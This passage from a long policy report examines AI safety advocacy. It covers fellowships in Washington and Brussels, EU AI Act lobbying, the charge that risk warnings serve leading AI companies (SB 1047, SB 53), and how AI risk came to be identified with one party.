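### Inexperience, and what a veteran would change

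None of the critics Politico quoted complained that the fellows were bad at their jobs, though beginners do have a lot to learn. Victoria Houed, who went to the Speaker's office through TechCongress, told Roll Call that she had arrived knowing only what she saw in the news, and hadn't realised how much leadership posts, committees and seniority mattered. She learned this in an office with experienced colleagues, while a volunteer advocate may learn it by making a mistake that annoys someone. Lars Erik Schonander used to brief congressional staff for a think tank, but felt odd recommending policy without ever having worked on the Hill, so he took a fellowship there.

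Horizon would have the same donors, and face the same questions about their interests, even if every fellow had twenty years' experience in Congress. The worry about crowding out might even grow, because experienced fellows could get more done. The AAAS programme had been running for fifty years when Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for its AI specialists in the Senate, and it received much the same criticism as Horizon.

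Inexperience may have mattered more in how Horizon began. A founder who had spent years around congressional ethics disputes would probably have expected a reporter to ask about money and had a figure ready. He might also have foreseen how a phrase about sharing the donor's interests would read later.

### Whether offices stopped taking fellows

No congressional office has publicly said that it gave up Horizon fellows because of Politico's article. The available figures suggest that offices are still willing to host them. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements in an undated assessment, the total has since passed 100, and Horizon says it still finds a host for nearly every fellow. But because a fellow can approach several hosts, an office could quietly decide against Horizon fellows with little effect on that success rate.

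The campaign against effective altruism in 2026 is a harder test, because the executive branch both criticises the movement and hosts fellows. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior administration figures were attacking the movement by mid-September. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces the quarrel to a Defense Department post that called for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The department has taken Horizon fellows and hired former ones. According to AFP, Trump adviser David Sacks has called organisations tied to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and a fellowship that began inside Open Philanthropy would be an easy target for such attacks.

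It isn't clear whether any fellow has lost or been denied a job because of the campaign. Horizon's deadline for the 2027 fellowship was 30 August, about two weeks before the attacks began in earnest, so people applied without knowing the attacks were coming. The applicants are due to start approaching agencies and congressional offices in April.

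## Advocates, fellows and funders in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before Congress had a draft AI law to debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, opened a Brussels office within a few months. AI safety advocates there have helped shape binding rules for the most powerful models, and have attracted much less public criticism than the fellows and funders in Washington.

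### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each decide on their own amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet in private "trilogues" to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council vote on. After that, officials and outside experts work out what the law requires in practice.

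| Stage | Date for the AI Act | How an outside group can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | Answer the public consultation or meet the officials drafting it |
| Council position | December 2022 | Persuade a national ministry, often in its own capital |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | Give wording to the rapporteur (the member in charge of the bill) or to another member willing to propose it |
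| Trilogues | June to December 2023 | Reach one of the few negotiators or a government that instructs them |
| Codes and guidance | From September 2024 | Join a working group or send written comments |

Most Commission proposals become law in some form, whereas most bills in Congress die in committee. Advocates in Brussels therefore spend less time looking for a sponsor and more time on wording, which favours groups with good lawyers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to national governments during the trilogues. Meta had copied the layout of the negotiators' working paper and added a column for its preferred text. Few non-profits could have produced such a document.

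### The Transparency Register

The three institutions jointly run the Transparency Register, a public database of groups that try to influence them. No law requires groups to join, but commissioners and their senior officials meet only registered lobbyists, and Parliament gives long-term passes only to registered groups, so any serious group signs up. It then declares its goals, the legislation it tracks, its staff and roughly what it spends. A non-profit must also name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget.

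For AI safety groups, the donor rule is the biggest difference from Washington, where lobbying disclosures usually leave donors out. But American lobbyists who break the disclosure law risk fines or prison, while the main penalty in Brussels is removal from the register.

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) says the register contains many errors and has too few staff to check entries. Of 189 companies and trade associations that declared at least €1 million, at least 16 gave implausibly high figures, so totals based on the register are approximate. According to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), the digital industry's declared spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the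 number of full-time industry lobbyists at about 890. FLI's Brussels team had three people in 2022.

### The argument for covering general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by its use, with strict rules for a program that screens job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, didn't fit this scheme because their developers don't know what each customer will do with them.

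FLI and its allies wanted the developers covered too. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a letter from ten civil society organisations, published about five weeks before ChatGPT came out. The organisations argued that developers and the businesses using their models should share responsibility according to how much control and money each has. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't retrain that model, so a rule that binds only the small firm doesn't apply to the company that can fix the model's faults.

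People can accept this argument without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The signatories included EDRi and Access Now, which campaign for digital rights. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a similar argument from researchers better known for studying AI's present harms. They included Timnit Gebru, who had corrected Senator Murphy a few weeks earlier.

FLI also made a fairly good impression. In a November 2022 Politico report relayed by NEWS.am, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic". He said they had legal and technical expertise but sometimes worried too much. Mark Brakel, who led FLI's European policy work, was a former diplomat. The report also named two possible liabilities, FLI's ties to effective altruism and its donor Elon Musk, who was then laying off much of Twitter's staff.

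The Council's position, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, already applied some duties to general-purpose systems. That was too soon for ChatGPT to have been the reason, so earlier lobbying may have mattered, though FLI was only one of several groups making the argument. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed that developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Brando Benifei, one of its two rapporteurs, told Fortune (Vanham, 2023) that existential risks "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either", and that the law was mainly about everyday life.

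The Future of Life Institute's (2023) requests to the trilogue negotiators also covered third-party assessments and a new AI Office. It got the office, which sits inside the Commission, but the final Act doesn't require an outside assessment before a general-purpose model is released. Every developer of such a model has to document it. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text mentions loss of human control as one such risk but doesn't mention extinction.

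### The pushback of late 2023

The rules for powerful AI models nearly failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for them, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. These three represented about 47 percent, so they needed only one more government to join them.

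Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives much of the credit to two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both said strict rules would prevent Europe from building its own AI industry. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Mistral was only a few months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. Evidently, a company new to Brussels can still win if it hires someone with the right connections.

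After 36 hours of talks in December, the negotiators dropped most of Parliament's obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. They kept the extra duties for the most powerful models, which were the rules AI safety advocates cared about most. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final law "perfectly manageable".

There is no sign that an advocate's mistake caused any of this. The three governments were protecting companies they hoped would become national champions. The walkout also came about a week before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, so the bad publicity effective altruism received after his removal can't explain it. Companies' access to officials probably explains more. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

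### The Talos fellowship and its main donor

The Talos Network runs the best-known European fellowship in AI policy. It began in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and offers an eight-week course, a week in Brussels and, for some fellows, a placement of four to six months. Most hosts are think tanks, including the Centre for Future Generations, which says in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos pays for the placements.

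The programme has become very competitive, with applications rising from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 course (Talos Network, 2024). By the network's own later count, 58 of 83 alumni had moved into work on advanced AI policy and safety, some of them at the AI Office.

Most of the money has historically come from Coefficient Giving, which also helped start Horizon in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network general support* records one grant of $662,378. In an appeal for its 2026 budget of €2.5 million, the Talos Network wrote that government institutions and think tanks can be sensitive about who funds outside fellows, and that some can't accept staff funded entirely by one American donor. It wanted €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government institutions.

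This suggests that advocates in Brussels can lose access because of who their donor is, though Talos has an obvious reason to stress the problem in a fundraising appeal and calls its evidence early. The institutions may also be objecting to a foreign donor, or to reliance on a single donor, rather than to effective altruism. The new money would be 8 percent of the budget, so an official who distrusted Coefficient Giving could point out that it had still helped pay for the fellow's training.

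Talos is also starting a programme for people with at least ten years' experience, because its hosts said senior people were scarce. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024), on the EA Forum, advises newcomers to start by learning how the EU works and suggests that jobs inside its institutions might make sense. This is ordinary career advice, but a critic could easily quote it as a plan for infiltration.

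### Criticism of effective altruism's influence

European critics have mostly attacked the movement's ideas. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, object to multiplying a small, speculative chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people. They say this makes any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights, look trivial, and gives guesses a false precision.

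The objection to false precision is strong, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave. The objection about future people is weaker, because extinction would deserve attention even if only people alive today counted. Müller and Spielkamp's example of the movement's direct influence on policymakers is a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in Washington.

CEPS, a large Brussels think tank, published an attack on longtermism as a "flawed philosophy" and expressed relief that the AI Act left out human extinction, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had mentioned in a speech (CEPS, 2024). Yet Talos lists CEPS among the hosts for its fellows' placements.

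A more specific suspicion concerns the Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, but companies can demonstrate compliance by following it. Thirteen outside experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). A Talos alumnus co-chaired one of the working groups. The second draft required companies to check for dangers such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but made checks for many risks to rights and democracy optional. The third draft also made checks for large-scale illegal discrimination optional.

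Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* found that Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words, though someone worried about effective altruism could see its priorities in that list, and advocates who feared catastrophe may have been content with it. Companies that build models had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves. FLI's Risto Uuk sided with the critics, saying that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

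The most direct criticism came from *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published in March by MLex, a subscription news service on regulation. The article reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe holds increasing sway over an ethics tradition based on human rights. That could affect which risks the office makes companies address first. But "links" can mean anything from a past fellowship to a firm belief, and a unit responsible for systemic risks will naturally attract people who worry about them.

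Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, told a member of Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds (reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She was responding to a question about technical capacity, not to Bertuzzi's report. Those backgrounds are evidence against a charge of incompetence but not against one of bias, since an engineer can be an effective altruist.

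Recruitment problems may explain part of the pattern. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that staff must be EU citizens and that hiring takes months, during which candidates accept other jobs. People who think AI could be catastrophic are probably more willing than others to wait. Transformer is itself connected to FLI and Talos. It discloses that FLI funds its publisher, the Tarbell Center, and the founder of Talos left Talos to run the center.

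### Why the backlash has been small

No EU institution is known to have cancelled a meeting, removed a clause or dismissed anyone because of effective altruism. The closest known reaction is the wariness that Talos describes. Officials may have reacted privately, but nothing like the Trump administration's campaign has happened in Brussels.

One reason is probably who pays the staff. A charity paid Horizon's fellows to work inside congressional offices, whereas the EU pays the AI Office's officials itself and Talos fellows mostly go to think tanks. Advocates also asked for something that rights groups wanted, in a law already in progress.

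A cause is also less likely to become tied to one party in Brussels, because no group holds a majority in Parliament and every law needs a coalition. In June 2023, members approved Parliament's position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The two rapporteurs were a social democrat and a liberal.

Finally, watchdogs have had a bigger target in industry lobbying. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and only nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in workshops the Commission had held beforehand. In spring 2026 negotiators failed to agree on a delay to the Act's high-risk rules, mainly because they disagreed about machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. A delay became law in July. When von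 der Leyen chose the chairman of Siemens as an AI adviser in June, Benifei objected that the company had lobbied fiercely to weaken the Act, according to *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*.

The advocates' luck may not last. Politico investigated Horizon once its fellows were working for senators writing AI legislation, and Bertuzzi's report appeared a few months before the Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A company facing a large fine would have good reason to ask whether the officials responsible were impartial.

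## The charge that AI risk warnings serve the leading AI companies

In Brussels, critics mostly accused AI companies of weakening the rules, but some of the best-known American critics say the leading companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. They say people who warn of catastrophe are helping these companies, knowingly or not. Even a sincere, well-prepared advocate can face this charge.

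### Regulatory capture and the bootleggers

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't, such as keeping new competitors out. Later economists widened the idea to include firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials have to ask those companies how it works.

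In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. He had reviewed proposed regulations for a White House council in the 1970s and expected businesses to oppose the costly ones, but some industry representatives feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he compared this to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. According to the Cato Institute, Yandle came to believe that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter.

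The bootleggers and the Baptists don't have to cooperate, or even meet. The model explains how a rule gets passed, so it isn't evidence that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol or that AI safety advocates are wrong about AI. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "crude".

### From Andreessen to Sacks

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He published it on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate to license the most powerful AI models. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the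 bootleggers usually win, and gave the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. He said that reformers wanted the act to break up the biggest banks, but that those banks turned it to their own advantage. He repeated the argument in July on a podcast sponsored by his firm (Fortune, 2023).

Andreessen also said that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This stretches Yandle's model, in which the bootlegger gains because the rule hurts a competitor. A researcher with a grant gains from public concern whether or not any rule passes. Such a financial interest is a fair reason to check the researcher's work carefully, and an equally good reason to check the work of an investor whose companies would have to pay for regulation.

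In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that called AI "a real and mysterious creature", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts. Sacks also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

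The criticism soon extended to groups with no connection to Anthropic. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California to impose rules on the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, but Nolan (2025) points out in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman's firm had invested in the company. Elon Musk, who sided with Sacks, ran a competitor.

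### The argument in steps

Put in order, the charge runs as follows.

1. The rules that AI safety advocates want carry fixed costs, which are about the same for any developer.
2. Large developers can bear these costs more easily than small ones.
3. The large developers know this, and support the rules for that reason.
4. Advocates take money from these companies or from people close to them.

Critics conclude that policymakers should treat the warnings as lobbying for the companies. That follows only if the money or the friendships changed what the advocates say, which is very unlikely for some of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligent AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and PauseAI wants to ban the product that both companies are trying to build.

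An example with invented figures makes the claim about fixed costs easier to judge. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year for staff, testing and audits, and each keeps 15 percent of its revenue as profit before paying for the rule.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Profit without the rule | $7.5 million | $1,500 million |
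| Profit if both must comply | −$2.5 million | $1,490 million |
| Profit if firms under $500 million are exempt | $7.5 million | $1,490 million |

The rule costs the small developer 20 percent of its revenue and the large one 0.1 percent, so the small developer makes a loss and may close. But the large developer doesn't automatically gain, because even if it took over all of its failed rival's customers, it would earn an extra $7.5 million, less than the $10 million it pays to comply. Two such rivals would have to close before it profited from the rule. A company that supports a rule in order to profit from it is therefore counting on the rule to remove a good deal of competition.

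An exemption for small developers removes the reason to make that bet, because the large company still pays $10 million and the small one pays nothing. But the exemption protects beginners much better than it protects companies starting to catch up with the leaders, because a company's profit falls when it crosses the threshold. A developer with revenue of $490 million makes a profit of $73.5 million. Once its revenue reaches $500 million it has to comply, and its profit won't return to $73.5 million until revenue reaches about $557 million.

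The rule can also hurt small companies indirectly. A start-up that builds its product on a large developer's free model pays nothing under the rule, but it loses its supply of models if the developer decides that releasing them for free has become too risky.

Jeremy Kahn, an editor at Fortune, accepts that regulation somewhat favours big companies but doubts that this matters much. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) observes that restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is somewhat weak, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training an advanced AI model, and a city needs many restaurants whatever the rules are.

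### Whether licensing would entrench the leaders

Licensing is the critics' strongest example, because a regulator can refuse or delay a licence even for a company that could pay a fixed compliance cost. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had also objected to Horizon's fellows, told Politico that only some companies would be able to meet the requirements. She expected licensing to entrench existing monopolies, and worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would contribute to this.

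Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would "create unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have vast resources". He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they were building less dangerous systems that needed no licence.

Levine and Raji were mostly talking about different companies. Levine was right about start-ups that never intend to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's, and Raji was right about those that do, since they would need permission from a regulator that their established competitors already knew well. The threshold is also set in computing operations, so as computing gets cheaper, it gradually applies to smaller developers unless someone raises it.

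The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked for it, but Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Critics accused both companies of wanting a cartel, but Anthropic was then publicly against the policy most likely to create one.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is the best test of what the companies wanted, because it was a strict bill on catastrophic risk that nearly became law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Its co-sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an economic justice group called Economic Security California Action, and Encode.

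In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a version with sensitive details removed;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure;
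- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. It included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which a cartel would have had little reason to want.

Earlier, tougher versions of the bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, made false statements to it punishable as perjury, and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm had happened. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only if legislators narrowed it. In August, legislators dropped the agency and the perjury provision and restricted penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also clarified that a company modifying someone else's model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million on the changes.

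Dario Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) notes that the company had helped influence the revisions. If this was capture, it was the other kind, in which a company gets a rule softened.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Meta objected especially to holding developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them. Musk, whose company xAI was still trying to catch up, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers signed a letter supporting it, which put many of them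 at odds with their employers. Andreessen had accused AI executives of wanting regulation, but most of them opposed this bill, and his own firm campaigned against it too.

OpenAI's opposition counts heavily against the simple version of the charge, since OpenAI had asked for licensing only 15 months earlier, but doesn't completely refute it. A company might want a federal licence it helps design and still oppose a state law it doesn't control. It might also be comfortable asking for regulation when it expects none.

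A separate charge concerned Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that sold tools for testing and securing AI models. In July 2024 the publication Pirate Wires pointed out that a bill his organisation co-sponsored would make developers pay for safety audits, which could bring Gray Swan business. Hendrycks answered that he would give up his stake, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs. He also advised xAI, but took a salary of one dollar and no shares.

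Hendrycks made a mistake, by the standard used here, in holding that stake while promoting the bill, because he could have known how it would look. A seasoned lobbyist would probably have told him to sell before the bill was introduced. It is much harder to show that the mistake changed any policymaker's conduct. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, more than a month after the story appeared, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day.

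Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The sponsors had used that same limit as their main answer to the claim that the bill would crush start-ups. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. His message didn't mention Hendrycks or regulatory capture. He was under pressure from technology companies and prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, so he may have had reasons he didn't state.

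### What the companies wanted in 2025 and 2026

The companies disagreed more after the veto. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic opposed a proposal in Congress to block such laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047. It was the only major AI company to do so before the bill passed, and OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed one of these supporters, Encode.

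SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller developers and that start-ups are among its most important customers. Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", but Sacks made that accusation about a month later.

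The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic was trying to destroy start-ups, but a weaker one to the claim that the company benefits in other ways. Anthropic had been publishing the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires since 2023, so complying added little expense. The law also prevented its rivals from saving money by dropping their own plans. Amodei's support for strict controls on chip exports is similarly ambiguous. He presents them as a matter of national security, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

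Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. He said a regulator would make AI models wait in long queues for approval, like customers at a motor vehicle office. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He added that whether regulation leads to regulatory capture depends on its content.

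In September he went further and called for the leading developers to coordinate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his essay within hours, according to The Stanford Review. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was helping to fund the industry's super PAC. A slowdown agreed among the leaders deserves more suspicion than a disclosure law. Competing firms that jointly decide how fast to improve their products can protect their positions, particularly if the government binds everyone else to the same pace. But a slowdown that binds only the leaders gives their rivals time to catch up. Whether the capture charge holds therefore depends on terms that the companies have not settled.

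Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares the advocates' fears, says on his blog, thezvi, that AI companies discourage their current staff from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if such talk were a marketing or lobbying strategy. This is suggestive evidence against the charge, though a company might want its chief executive to give a careful warning and its engineers to keep quiet. Some current employees do speak, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did when he published his estimate.

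### What policy experts said about capture

The most careful study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), found that experts were mainly worried about something other than risk warnings serving the leading AI companies. It defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company that helps to pass a good law hasn't captured anyone. The study is based on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

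Most interviewees feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said developers hadn't yet made enough money from AI to be thinking about protecting a market. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when the billion-dollar cost of a single training run already keeps small companies out. The former staffer described the subtler motive of turning a company's existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them.

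Most interviewees also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as an important way for industry to influence policy. Their examples included telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. But a company could also set the agenda by talking about extinction.

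The study is small, and the first author chose the interviewees partly for convenience. He was also a fellow at RAND, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so a critic could fairly ask for an independent team to repeat the work. One of the reasons the interviewees gave no longer holds, because Anthropic now has a very large market to protect. Its revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by August 2026.

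Later research suggests the same. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of companies or governments using methods to capture AI policy. The most common justifications were arguments for fewer rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. The count describes what journalists reported, and the researchers say it doesn't measure how much capture there is.

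### Ties that feed the suspicion, and disclosures that answer it

Advocates' own choices, and those of their funders, have made the charge easier to believe. The closest ties are between Open Philanthropy and the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz ran. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Jaan Tallinn led. Tallinn's fund has also supported two of the groups that co-sponsored and lobbied for SB 1047, a bill Anthropic hesitated to support.

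Very little of this comes from inexperience. A small group of people became worried about AI at about the same time, and some of them started companies while others gave away money. A veteran lobbyist would have warned them how their friendships would look but couldn't have undone them. Andreessen also made his accusation in the same month that the Center for AI Policy opened, so he can hardly have been responding to mistakes by amateur lobbyists.

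Joint campaigns add to the impression that AI companies and independent advocates share a single interest. Company executives and independent advocates signed the same statement on extinction in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier. Encode helped to organise the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. The Stanford Review points out that another organiser, Steven Adler, had donated to a political committee that also receives money that originated with Anthropic, though donating to a cause that a company also supports is quite different from taking the company's money.

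The same article says that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic and that the company is among their top contributors. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings normally combine gifts from employees and from a company's political committee. Still, a staffer who saw Anthropic near the top of the list would reasonably want to know more.

Disclosure helps most when it addresses the specific interest at issue. By giving up his shares, Hendrycks removed the motive that critics had identified. Moskovitz's promise to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy answers the charge that he wants to get richer, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. Much more money is now at stake, because investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. An advocacy group could state whether its major donors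 hold shares in AI companies.

People on both sides of the regulation debate have reason to want industry ties disclosed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that policymakers might have read an influential AI policy paper very differently had they known about its authors' undisclosed industry ties. The same rule should apply to papers that recommend stricter laws, and to officials and advisers who later join the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report that prepared the way for SB 53, has since agreed to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. There is no evidence that he expected the job when he worked on the report, but critics will ask whether he did.

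Advocates can disclose ties that they can't sell or give up. Open Philanthropy's web page about its 2017 grant to OpenAI stated that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Critics have cited the relationship ever since. The disclosure didn't remove the conflict of interest, but it let policymakers learn about it from the funder and decide how much weight to give the funder's advice.

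## How AI risk became identified with one party

An advocate can answer a staffer's question about money by disclosing a donor, but that does little to help if the staffer already assumes the advocate belongs to the other party. In 2023 neither party had a position on warnings of AI catastrophe, but by September 2026 the Trump administration was treating them as a left-wing cause.

### How an issue acquires a party label

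Most people don't have time to form a view on every policy, so they take cues from politicians they already trust. In *Party over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave students a report about a welfare plan that was generous in some versions and strict in others. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. Students who were told which party supported the plan mostly sided with their own party, whatever the plan contained, and believed they had judged it on its merits. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) got a similar result with Donald Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Republicans moved towards whichever position the researchers attributed to him.

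Stephen Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, also found that an opposing leader's support for a policy pushed people away from it more strongly than their own leader's support attracted them. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) argue that this helps explain why Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change after prominent Democrats dominated early news coverage of it.

Presidents have a particularly strong effect on whether an issue becomes partisan. Frances Lee (2008) studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators split along party lines more often when the president had put an issue on his agenda, even on issues that didn't normally divide left from right. An advocate who wins over a president therefore also gives the other party a reason to object.

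People in Washington can associate AI risk with one party even if voters don't. Voters have to hear about the disagreement often enough to learn which side their party takes, and a local concern, such as a data centre planned for their town, may shape their views more than party does.

### From shared curiosity to Biden's order

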